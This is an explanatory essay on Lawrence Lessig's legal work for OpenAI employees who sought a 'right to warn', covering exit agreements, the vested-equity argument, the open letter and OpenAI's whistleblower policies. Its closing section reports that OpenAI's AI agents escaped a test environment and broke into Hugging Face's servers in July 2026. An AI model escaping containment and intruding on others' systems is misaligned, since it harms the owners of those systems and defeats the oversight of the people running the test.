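# Lawrence Lessig's Legal Work for the OpenAI "Right to Warn" Employees

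## What kept OpenAI's departing employees quiet, and what did they ask for?

In the spring of 2024 Lawrence Lessig, a professor at Harvard Law School, began giving free legal help to current and former employees of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They wanted to speak publicly about dangers they saw in the technology they had helped build, but feared the consequences. On 4 June 2024 eleven OpenAI insiders and two researchers from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to punish staff for reporting serious risks, even when nobody had broken a law. Less than three weeks earlier, the public had first learned what OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign.

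### The exit agreement

When employees joined OpenAI, they signed a confidentiality agreement (often called an NDA), a promise not to reveal the company's non-public information. Most technology companies ask for one. When employees left, they received an exit agreement that contained a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, even if the criticism was true and drew on nothing secret.

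*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Kelsey Piper, Vox, 17 May 2024) described the terms. The promise lasted for life, and even acknowledging that it existed broke it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the share in the company's value that they had already earned as pay. For many staff, that share was worth millions of dollars.

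The last term is unusual because companies that buy silence from departing staff usually pay with something new, such as extra severance money, whereas OpenAI offered its leavers what they already had. On 22 May, Vox published a follow-up based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. They included the founding papers of the company that held staff equity, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman signed in April 2023. Under those papers, leavers would lose their vested equity unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days. A lawyer would normally take that phrase to mean a waiver of claims, in which a person agrees not to sue over past events, but the release OpenAI sent included the lifelong ban on criticism.

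In two cases that Vox reviewed, departing employees had less than 60 days to decide because the offer expired after seven. One asked for another week to read the papers and the other asked for two. OpenAI's representatives pushed back, warning the second that not signing could affect the equity. Another departing employee declined to sign and found a lawyer. OpenAI then told him that without a signature he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales at which staff of a private company can turn their shares into cash. Equity that a person can never sell is worth very little to them, so this threat could put almost as much pressure on him to sign as the first, while the company could still truthfully say that it had taken nobody's equity away. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did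 not expect this to change. The founding papers still gave the company full discretion over who could sell.

A court might well not have upheld these terms. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". But a departing employee with a week to decide could hardly risk several million dollars on a court ruling, and those who had already signed could not warn the next person. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the company bound hundreds of former employees this way while many current staff did not know about it.

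Former employees gave different accounts of how much money had kept them quiet. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left about a year before, wrote in a post reproduced by Fortune (2024) that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity." *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprinted an account in which Beth Barnes, another former employee, said that financial penalties had never affected her decisions and that she had assumed the clause could not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She gave more weight to the confidentiality agreement, the informal ways a laboratory can make life harder for a critic or the critic's friends, and researchers' wish to remain neutral experts. If Barnes is right, cancelling the exit agreements would free people to criticise OpenAI using public information but leave much of the rest of the problem in place.

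Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and had no equity at stake, received an email releasing him from his promise not to criticise the company. He then noticed that the secrecy clause still barred him from mentioning the release, because doing so would reveal the promise. He wrote back to ask for permission to mention it, and got it.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo broke the pattern. He joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher who forecast AI progress. By his account, in a New York Times story that the NZ Herald also ran, he told Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety" and spend more on guarding against the risks; Altman seemed to agree, but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, telling his team that he had lost confidence in OpenAI to behave responsibly as its systems neared human-level intelligence. When the exit papers arrived,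 he and his wife thought it over, and he told the company that he could not sign because he did not consider the policy ethical.

Kokotajlo expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. He valued his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million when he spoke to the New York Times, and TIME later put it at about $2 million. The figures probably differ because the shares can't be freely traded and so have no exact price. In a LessWrong thread started by simeon_c, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity was at least 85% of his family's net worth. When another user asked what that meant, he confirmed that the family was giving up $85 for every $15 it kept. At his own valuation, the family had about $2 million and would have been left with about $300,000.

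In return, Kokotajlo kept the right to say that OpenAI was reckless, but he still could not use internal documents to prove it. He pointed out in the same thread that the confidentiality agreement from his first days at the company still bound him. This limit explains a good deal about the letter that followed and the complaints about it.

Kokotajlo posted the comment about his net worth on 11 May, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. It spread quickly on social media. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned on 14 May, as did Jan Leike, who led its long-term safety team with him, and people wondered why former staff were saying so little. Piper explained why in her report on 17 May. Kokotajlo's comment may have prompted her reporting; she cited his case but has not confirmed this. Altman apologised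 the next day, and OpenAI soon began to withdraw the terms. Kokotajlo kept his equity, but he could not have known he would when he refused the terms.

### A gap in the law

Whistleblower law forbids employers to punish workers for certain kinds of disclosure, and most of it covers reports of illegal activity. An employee who reports investor fraud to a regulator, for example, has some protection. But in 2024 American law had few rules about how thoroughly a company must test an AI model or when a model is too dangerous to release. An employee who thought reckless testing was endangering the public might well have had no violation to report.

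In a statement that thezvi reprinted, Hilton gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy for measuring dangerous capabilities in its models, which he thought was well drafted. If OpenAI were in a hurry and gave the responsible team too little time to do the work properly, it would break a public commitment, but a voluntary one, so there might be no crime and no regulator with a reason to listen. An employee could complain to the company, but telling anyone else would breach the confidentiality agreement. Under OpenAI's contracts, such a breach had long been grounds for dismissal, which could also cost the employee their vested equity. OpenAI had recently dropped the threat to equity, and Hilton gave it credit for that, but the company could still fire employees and sue them for damages.

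### What the letter asked for

Thirteen people signed the letter. Eleven came from OpenAI: five former employees who gave their names (Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler) and six anonymous signers, four of whom still worked there. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The New York Times counted nine OpenAI insiders in the group, but the published letter has eleven. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known scientists in AI, endorsed the letter.

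No current OpenAI employee signed by name. Nanda was the only named signatory still employed at one of the two companies. He said he had nothing in particular to warn about, and he signed partly to make clear that the demand applied to every leading laboratory.

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not retaliate for such criticism by interfering with a person's vested economic benefits.
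2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous process by which current and former employees can take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which these people may raise concerns with the same bodies or with the public, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
4. It will not retaliate against current and former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

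The first of these would have dealt with the exit agreement. Only the fourth concerns the confidentiality agreement, and it is the one people argued about. It is easy to misread because what it allows depends on whether the company has an adequate anonymous process that reaches the board, regulators and an independent body. If the company has one, employees must use it first and may go public only once it has failed. If not, they may go to the public directly. Either way, they should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

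So the company has a good deal of control over which rule applies. If it builds a proper channel, its employees lose their reason to go straight to a newspaper. Saunders and Ziegler both argued that the demand was meant to get such a channel built and used. Its weakness is that the letter has no test for "adequate" or "failed" and names nobody to judge, which in practice would leave the decision to a worried employee.

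### The objections

In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), the technology journalist Casey Newton warned readers not to expect jaw-dropping allegations. The one specific complaint he found in the New York Times story came from Kokotajlo, who said he had been told that Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Some OpenAI staff believed that this version contained the unreleased model GPT-4, but Microsoft denied using any OpenAI model in the tests. Newton also complained that open letters of this kind contain little about what safe development would look like. Three days later, he and his co-host interviewed Kokotajlo on their podcast Hard Fork, in *A Conversation With Prime Minister Justin Trudeau of Canada* (2024), about why he had risked almost $2 million to warn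 of a reckless culture.

Newton himself gave the obvious reply, that the signatories' agreements forbade them to say more. This is fair but slightly uncomfortable, because an outsider cannot tell someone who is barred from sharing damning evidence from someone who has none. A better reply may be that the request never depended on a scandal. Nanda had no accusation to make and signed anyway, and Newton agreed that employees should be able to talk about the risks they see.

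Kokotajlo also seems to have been right about his one specific complaint, for which there is now more evidence than there was in 2024. In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that Microsoft had given Indian users an early ChatGPT model before its required safety review (quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*). Hilton, by then on the record, said that the breach "was kind of completely ignored." A book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, excerpted and summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, also describes a GPT-4 test in India that lacked the joint committee's approval. Microsoft then confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing there, according to a single report, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), in the Indian news outlet Madhyamam.

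A more serious objection came from Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI. In posts that thezvi collected, he agreed that whistleblower protections should exist and called the spirit of the letter sensible. But he thought that leaking a frontier laboratory's confidential information could be dangerous even when the motive was good, and that the fourth principle would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary. He also worried about trust. He argued that laboratory leaders had long let their staff talk openly about AI catastrophe on the understanding that nobody gave away secrets. Product teams, he said, would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if those researchers might later block a launch or attack it in public. Achiam would have preferred a narrow right to discuss risk without disclosing confidential material.

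Amanda Askell of Anthropic, a rival laboratory, replied that colleagues had asked her into launch discussions knowing she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience answers part of Achiam's point, but it does not show whether colleagues would still trust someone who went to the press rather than objecting in a meeting. Achiam's alternative, a right limited to non-confidential discussion, would not cover Hilton's example, because the fact that the team had no time to finish its tests is itself confidential.

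Mowshowitz took a position in between. He did not accept that the letter asked for carte blanche, and he supported the first three principles, but he thought the fourth would do more harm than good as written. He argued that in a true emergency, a person should break the rules and take the consequences. He also distinguished between being fired, losing equity, and being sued, which the letter treats together as retaliation. He thought it highly reasonable to ask companies at least not to sue or blacklist someone who sounds the alarm. This looks like the most workable version of the demand, since a company could hardly be expected to keep sharing secrets with an employee who had just published some, but it could still refrain from ruining that person financially.

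OpenAI's response did not address any of this. Its spokeswoman Lindsey Held said that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", and would keep talking to governments and civil society. She also pointed to a new safety and security committee and to existing ways for staff to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. According to AIWI, the hotline had been running since April 2024. The signatories wanted a channel that also reached regulators and outside experts and whose anonymity employees could check, so a company hotline met at most part of their request. Ziegler told CNN that it was "really hard to tell from the outside" how seriously OpenAI took its commitments on safety testing.

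## What did Lessig do for the employees, and what did he argue?

Lawrence Lessig became known for his work in internet and copyright law. He founded Creative Commons, a nonprofit whose free licences let authors share their work. He had already represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, who leaked internal company documents about the harm its platform did.

### The clients

After the Vox report on the exit agreements, Lessig approached Kokotajlo and offered his services pro bono, and Kokotajlo accepted. Other people from OpenAI were contacting Kokotajlo at the time, and he told those who felt as he did that he knew a good lawyer. Lessig had ten clients when he wrote an opinion article for CNN in June 2024. About a week later, he told Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site, that he had fifteen.

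These clients overlapped with the people who signed the letter, but the two groups were not the same. AIWI describes Lessig as representing the group behind the letter, while *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (Frazier, Lessig and Patja, 2024), a podcast episode from the legal site Lawfare, refers to "some of those employees". Eleven signatories came from OpenAI, so at least four of the fifteen clients cannot have signed. If all fifteen had left the company, as Gazetteer SF reported, then at least eight had not signed, because only seven of the signatories were former OpenAI employees. The higher figure is less certain because Gazetteer SF also wrongly described every signatory as a former employee, and Bloomberg Tax's *AI Workers Seek Whistleblower Cover to Expose Emerging Threats* (2024) counts current OpenAI employees among the people Lessig represented.

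Lessig's advice to his clients is confidential, so people outside the group know little about his legal work. He told Gazetteer SF that his clients still worried about liability if they spoke out, but he would not say how big a risk Kokotajlo had taken by appearing on a podcast. He hoped OpenAI would let its former staff talk without fear of a lawsuit. If it did not, he was considering "every legal option", including suing the company or asking legislators for a new law.

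AIWI's detailed history of the case mentions no lawsuit by these clients against OpenAI. It does mention a complaint that OpenAI whistleblowers made in July 2024 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. AIWI does not name the whistleblowers' lawyer, so there is no good reason to attribute the complaint to Lessig.

### Is vested equity a wage?

Lessig's legal argument against the exit agreement was short:

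1. California law treats vested equity as wages, because the employee has already done the work that earned it.
2. An employer owes an employee those wages when they leave, and cannot attach new conditions to paying them.
3. OpenAI attached a new condition, the non-disparagement agreement.
4. So an employee could refuse to sign, keep the equity and criticise the company.

"I get to walk away with the wages I got," Lessig told Gazetteer SF. He thought this was "pretty clear" and expected OpenAI to eventually say so.

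Suppose an engineer receives equity worth $2 million that vests evenly over four years, and she leaves after two, having earned $1 million of it. OpenAI can cancel the other $1 million, as most companies would, because she has not done the work for it. It can also offer her $100,000 of new money to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which she can refuse. But under Lessig's argument, OpenAI cannot make her sign the agreement to keep the $1 million she has already earned.

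Ordinary contract law supports the same conclusion. A promise generally binds a person only if the other side gives something in return, and a company gives nothing when it hands over what it already owes. This rule might also release the employees who had signed. OpenAI could have answered that it gave them something else in the exit agreement, or that they had accepted the terms when they took the equity.

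The weakest point is the claim that equity counts as wages. In IBM v. Bajorek (1999), an IBM employee in California had made roughly $900,000 from stock options. He had agreed that IBM could take the profit back if he joined a competitor within six months, and he did. A federal appeals court held that California's wage law did not protect him, because an option is a right to buy shares, not money paid for work. The case closely resembles OpenAI's, since IBM was also reclaiming equity over something an employee did after leaving. But the California Supreme Court has the final say on California law, and in 2008 it rejected another part of the decision, about non-compete agreements.

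The California Supreme Court came closer to the question in Schachter v. Citigroup (2009). Schachter, a stockbroker, took part of his pay as discounted stock that he would lose if he resigned within two years. He resigned early, lost the stock and sued for the wages he had put into it. The court accepted that incentive pay can be a form of wages, but ruled against him because he had agreed to earn the stock by staying for two years and left before then.

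An OpenAI employee with vested equity had stayed, so on this point she would be in a better position than Schachter. But the court also let the plan's written terms decide when an employee had earned the stock. Under OpenAI's papers, departing employees would lose their vested equity unless they signed a general release. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that signing was another condition, like staying for two years, and that employees had not fully earned the equity until they signed.

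One reply is that "vested" normally means the employee has already met the conditions. Another is that even if OpenAI could insist on a general release, a release is a waiver of claims and does not include a lifelong ban on criticism. The second reply is probably stronger than the argument Lessig gave the press, because it depends only on what OpenAI's own documents meant and would work even if a court decided that equity is not a wage.

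The form of OpenAI's equity makes the outcome harder to predict. Gazetteer SF described Lessig's argument as being about vested options, but OpenAI's staff held profit participation units, which gave them a share of the company's future profits. A judge who followed Bajorek might think a claim on uncertain profits is even less like money than an option is. But California courts have long treated profit-sharing as wages, and these units look much like profit-sharing.

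Even if the argument had succeeded, OpenAI would still have controlled who could sell their units, and the confidentiality agreement would still have bound employees. Lessig allowed for that agreement by making an exception for terms that employees had already accepted. He considered Kokotajlo free to talk, but Kokotajlo said on Hard Fork that the agreement made giving details "tricky".

No court ruled on any of this. Altman had promised in May 2024 not to take back anyone's vested equity, which removed the most obvious reason to sue. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) credits media coverage for the company's retreat and describes the law's protection as scant. If Lessig was right, Kokotajlo was legally entitled to keep his equity, but he would have had to go to court to confirm it.

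### The case for a right to warn

Besides the return of the equity, Lessig wanted the law to protect employees who give warnings about AI. He argued that the people who build AI systems are likely to see dangers before anyone else, that regulators are far behind them, and that the companies cannot be relied on to deal with the dangers themselves. According to AIWI, he compared legal protection for these employees to having fire alarms in schools.

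Haugen's case helps explain why Lessig thought existing law was inadequate. She could use the SEC's whistleblower protections because she claimed that Facebook had misled its investors. An OpenAI employee who feared that a model was unsafe might have no such claim. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that potential whistleblowers do not want to guess whether a concern is financial enough for the SEC to cover. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who won a client a $104 million award in a tax-evasion case, told Bloomberg Tax that existing law would miss "the vast majority of issues" that a developing technology raises. He also expected courts to be reluctant to fill the gap if Congress did not.

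In the same article, Lessig called it naive to think AI companies could police themselves. He spoke of "100 ways" they could lose control of the technology and said "they're not going to take care of it".

Lessig had given his reasons in the summer in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024), an article for The Nation defending California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow safety protocols and would have protected insiders who reported breaches. Lessig wrote that it "makes real what the companies say they are already doing." He argued that some people in the industry admitted that its safety guidelines were inadequate, and that whistleblowers had already shown companies failing to follow them. Kokotajlo's complaint about Microsoft's test in India is an example of such a failure.

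Lessig supported both this solution and the different one in the open letter. Under a law like SB 1047, the rushed safety tests in Hilton's example could be illegal, so more ordinary whistleblower protection would work. But an employee might also see a danger that the company's protocol didn't address. A right to warn would protect that employee, while a law about following protocols might not.

Several members of Congress opposed the bill, objecting that it concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes and that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Lessig replied that the point was to act before there were any casualties, and that nobody would accept the same objection to regulating bioengineering. Critics also complained that the bill ignored harms such as misinformation and deepfakes, and he answered that a bill about wildfires is no worse for leaving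 out floods. He also pointed out that the companies likely to fall under the bill, including opponents such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, said their own models might soon pose severe risks.

That last point helps the employees most, because a company that publicly describes a danger as real can hardly justify punishing its staff for treating it as real. But Lessig's replies show only that the lack of a past disaster is a poor reason to do nothing. They do not help much in deciding how many mistaken warnings would be acceptable, or who should bear the consequences.

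The comparison with a fire alarm has the same gap. When a pupil sets off an alarm by mistake, everyone waits outside while somebody checks the building. A mistaken warning about an AI model could delay a product or expose a trade secret, and a year later experts might still disagree about whether there was any danger. Achiam's objection, that disclosures from a leading laboratory can themselves be dangerous, has no equivalent in a school. Schools also punish pupils who set off the alarm as a prank, so a right to warn would need some requirement of good faith. Still, the comparison holds in one important respect, since pupils don't have to show that a fire is illegal before raising the alarm.

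OpenAI held that its employees already had the protection they needed. Its spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois told Bloomberg Tax that company policy protected their right to raise issues with any government agency, though the company still forbade them to reveal trade secrets. In The Nation, Lessig had already described safety without a legal duty as "something they can promise but that they have no effective obligation to deliver". A company's promise not to retaliate has the same weakness, because the company can rewrite its own policy.

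He also worried that the little federal regulation that existed might not last. In August 2024 he warned that Donald Trump had promised to remove the Biden administration's AI protections if elected. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

Lessig spent much of his career arguing for open code and freely shared culture. But according to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's internet research institute, he argued in a July 2024 article for The Economist that some AI models should not be freely available, because the risk of catastrophe grows with their capabilities.

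### The brief in Musk's lawsuit

Lessig is known to have made only one court filing for former OpenAI employees, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, was suing the company and Altman for abandoning its nonprofit mission. On 11 April 2025, Lessig asked the federal court in California to accept an amicus brief, a written argument from people who are not parties to a case, on behalf of twelve former employees. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) lists their names. Four of them (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright) had signed the 2024 letter by name.

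The brief was mainly about who should control OpenAI. A nonprofit board governed the company, and OpenAI planned a restructuring that would give investors more power. The twelve argued that the nonprofit's control was central to the mission and a key reason they and many others had joined, according to Neowin's *Former OpenAI employees back Elon Musk's lawsuit over company restructure*. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that only its existing for-profit arm would change, becoming a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders.

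Todor Markov, one of the twelve, discussed the exit agreements in a three-page declaration. Altman had said in May 2024 that he did not know about the threat to vested equity. Markov declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew and how involved he was. He concluded that Altman was probably also lying about his commitment to OpenAI's charter, in which the company promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. He called the charter a "smoke screen".

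Altman had signed the papers that contained the threat, which gives some support to the accusation about the exit agreements, but his signature does not prove that he had read the clause. Markov's inference from the exit agreements to the charter relies on a guess about Altman's character. Markov had also gone to work for Anthropic, a competitor. But he told Goldman that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won, so he seems to have testified against his own financial interest. Under the terms that Vox described in 2024, a declaration like this could have cost a former employee all of their OpenAI equity.

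The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, did not accept the brief. In a footnote to her ruling that spring on OpenAI's attempt to have the case dismissed, she wrote that it contained factual assertions and would not help her decide the legal questions. This was a fairly ordinary reason, since judges generally want legal argument from an amicus, while facts should come from witnesses whom both sides can question. An amicus brief was therefore a poor way to present what the former employees could best offer, their firsthand knowledge of the company.

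Musk lost in May 2026, after three weeks of testimony. According to Fortune (2026), the jury took two hours to find that he had sued after the three-year time limit, and it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The German broadcaster DW reported that the jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The court did not consider the twelve's brief or answer the question they had raised.

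Less than two weeks after filing the brief, Lessig also joined the dispute under his own name. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reported that he was one of more than 30 people who signed an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the restructuring. Five of the twelve former employees also signed. This was a more promising route, since OpenAI needed both officials' approval.

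Lessig's later work has turned from protecting people who give warnings to how a government could respond to them. In autumn 2025 he and Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard colleague who once headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, taught a course called Legal Architecture for AI National Security Contingencies. According to Harvard Law School's *‘We don’t know what the risks are’* (2026), the course examined how well present and future laws could cope with AI, including what the Berkman Klein Center calls the "runaway threat" of a system that people can no longer control.

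## What changed at OpenAI, and did the campaign cause it?

OpenAI made its main concessions before the open letter appeared on 4 June 2024, giving up the harshest terms of its exit agreement within a week of the Vox report.

### Six days in May

Piper's report came out on 17 May. According to AIWI, Piper later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. Altman apologised on X the next day. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his post, which said that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign, because "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". According to Gizmodo, he also wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and "should have".

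The documents that Vox published on 22 May made this hard to believe. They showed Altman's signature on the founding papers, the signature of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, on the exit agreement, and that of Diane Yoon, then vice president for personnel, on notices telling departing employees that they must accept it. OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February and begun updating its papers in April. But Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Fallout* (2024) that Lightcap had signed papers with this kind of language as late as 29 April. Even if the executives learned of the clause only in February, they had more than two months to stop using it.

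Altman, Lightcap and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting that same Wednesday, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On Thursday 23 May, the company told former employees in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company also said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork and release former employees from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Kwon apologised for the distress the company had caused.

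In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Mowshowitz guessed that a few senior people, such as Dario Amodei, who left to co-found Anthropic, might have negotiated one. If so, the exception for mutual agreements meant that some of the people who knew most were still bound by their promise not to criticise OpenAI. Mowshowitz also doubted that the memo was legally binding, since the former employees had given nothing in return for it. The same rule of contract law cast doubt on many of the original promises. Still, a former employee who had relied on the memo would have a decent defence if OpenAI later sued.

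It is hard to know how many people the memo released. AIWI cites a LessWrong estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, but only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them. That small number is weak evidence, because most people have no reason to announce their release.

The memo did not mention tender offers, so OpenAI could still decide who was able to sell. It also did not change the confidentiality agreements, so former employees were now in the same position Kokotajlo had been in since he refused to sign.

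### Who or what moved the company?

Press coverage is the most likely cause. Altman apologised a day after Vox revealed the terms, and the memo followed a day after Vox published the documents. OpenAI said it was already revising the papers, which may be partly true. But a routine revision would have changed the terms for future leavers, and is unlikely to have led the company to write to hundreds of people who had already signed.

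OpenAI had other problems that week. Sutskever and Leike had just resigned, and the actress Scarlett Johansson had accused the company of giving ChatGPT a voice like hers after she turned down an offer to voice it. Employees were also unhappy about the agreements. These problems probably made OpenAI more eager to end the dispute quickly, though nobody outside the company can say by how much.

Kokotajlo's refusal came earlier in the sequence of events. Piper cited his case, but the idea that his comment prompted her reporting remains a guess. Business Insider noted that the second Vox story also drew on leaked documents and unnamed former employees, and those people were taking a risk too. Without Kokotajlo, the terms might still have come out, but the story would have lacked a named person who had turned down a large sum of money.

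Lessig's involvement came too late to explain much of this. He approached Kokotajlo after the Vox story, so he had no part in producing it, and Altman apologised only a day after it was published. Lessig could have been advising Kokotajlo by the time of the memo on 23 May. But there is no public record of any contact between Lessig and OpenAI before then, and the press coverage is enough to explain the memo.

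The open letter cannot have caused the memo, because it appeared twelve days later. The letter may have made it harder for OpenAI to break its promise, but that is an inference.

Anthropic's case is similar. In July 2024, after people on LessWrong began discussing similar terms in Anthropic's severance agreements, co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms. In May, someone who drafts such contracts for a living had told Mowshowitz that it would be surprising if Anthropic did not use them. The date of the change suggests that the scandal at OpenAI prompted it, since 1 June is two weeks after the Vox report and three days before the letter.

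### The complaint and the letters from Congress

In July 2024 anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers disclosed that they had complained to the SEC. They alleged that OpenAI's severance, confidentiality and employment agreements were illegally restrictive and discouraged staff from taking concerns to regulators. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports that one of them told the Washington Post the contracts sent a message that "we don't want … employees talking to federal regulators". OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures.

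In their complaint, the whistleblowers argued that the contracts broke existing SEC rules, which forbid companies to obstruct reports to the agency. The open letter's signatories, by contrast, wanted protection where existing law gave none. According to Whistleblower Network News, the whistleblowers' lawyer was Stephen Kohn, not Lessig. The SEC has not announced any action.

Five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii wrote to Altman on 22 July with twelve questions, and asked for answers by 13 August (U.S. Senate, 2024). They asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also asked it to give up any other term that could punish critics, including the power to exclude people from tender offers, which the memo had not mentioned. They noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers, and asked whether it did the same itself.

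The open letter did have a traceable effect here. The senators cited the New York Times story about it first, followed by a Vox article on the resignations from OpenAI's safety team and the Washington Post's article on the SEC complaint. For their question about non-disparagement agreements, they cited Vox's report on the leaked documents. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan cited the same New York Times story in their own letter. They also wrote that Microsoft had denied the Bing test in India, then reversed its denial after a former OpenAI employee spoke up.

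Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote in August to ask about any SEC investigation, the changes OpenAI had made to its agreements, and the number of employees who had asked for permission to talk to federal authorities. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) adds that he cited a report that OpenAI had sped through safety tests of its model GPT-4 Omni to meet a May launch date, despite employees' concerns. OpenAI denied cutting corners but said the launch had been stressful. Hilton had given a similar example of rushed testing in June.

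### OpenAI's policy against the letter's four principles

In October 2024 OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which it said was long-standing. No other leading AI company had published one. The three-page policy (OpenAI, 2024) banned retaliation and allowed reports to government agencies, but it treated complaints about launches and other business decisions as matters for the team in charge. An employee who thought a launch was rushing the safety tests could have been sent back to the team responsible.

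The 13-page version that OpenAI (2026) adopted on 12 January 2026 is better on this point. It has a separate category for AI safety concerns, and one of the listed examples is failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework, which is almost exactly Hilton's case. Compliance staff review the concern with experts and can pass it to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. They check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, but do not hold a formal investigation.

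The letter's first demand was an end to agreements that forbid criticism and to threats against vested equity. The policy covers neither, so employees must still rely on the May 2024 memo. The policy bans retaliation against people who use its procedures, but outside an appendix for the European Union, it applies only to people who currently work for OpenAI. Most of the people Lessig was helping in June 2024 had already left.

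OpenAI has gone furthest on anonymous reporting. Staff can use its Integrity Line without giving a name, and they can go to regulators, Congress or California's attorney general without telling the company. But Compliance decides which concerns reach the board, and no independent expert body receives reports, although the signatories had wanted one to. They had also asked for anonymity that employees could verify, but employees have to trust OpenAI's statement that it cannot access data that would identify an anonymous reporter. The 2026 policy also lacks the 2024 policy's ban on staff trying to find out who made an anonymous report.

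The policy encourages argument inside the company. It does not forbid employees to criticise OpenAI publicly if they reveal nothing confidential, but it does not promise to protect them if they do so.

OpenAI has not accepted the most disputed demand, which was to protect people who publish confidential information after other channels fail. The policy lists media leaks and unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI (2026) cited national security in saying that current and former employees still could not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

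According to the appendix for the European Union, EU law may protect a person who goes public after a report has brought no appropriate action within a set time, or who reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public interest. This is very close to what the signatories asked for, with conditions that their letter lacked. It is narrower in one way, because it concerns breaches of EU law, and a dangerous model may not breach any. But it weakens Achiam's objection that such a rule must amount to carte blanche, since OpenAI already has to operate under a version of it in Europe.

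AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged that OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI had sent these to the company beforehand, though OpenAI said its revision was already under way. AIWI still considered it unclear whether an employee could enforce the promise not to retaliate in court, and it found no way for employees to appeal the outcome. Even so, it called the policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company. The Future of Life Institute used a narrower measure, scoring companies for stating clearly that secrecy and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports. Anthropic received 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google seven, and Meta and xAI zero.

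### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In July OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak and Balesni worked on the company's investigation. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently.

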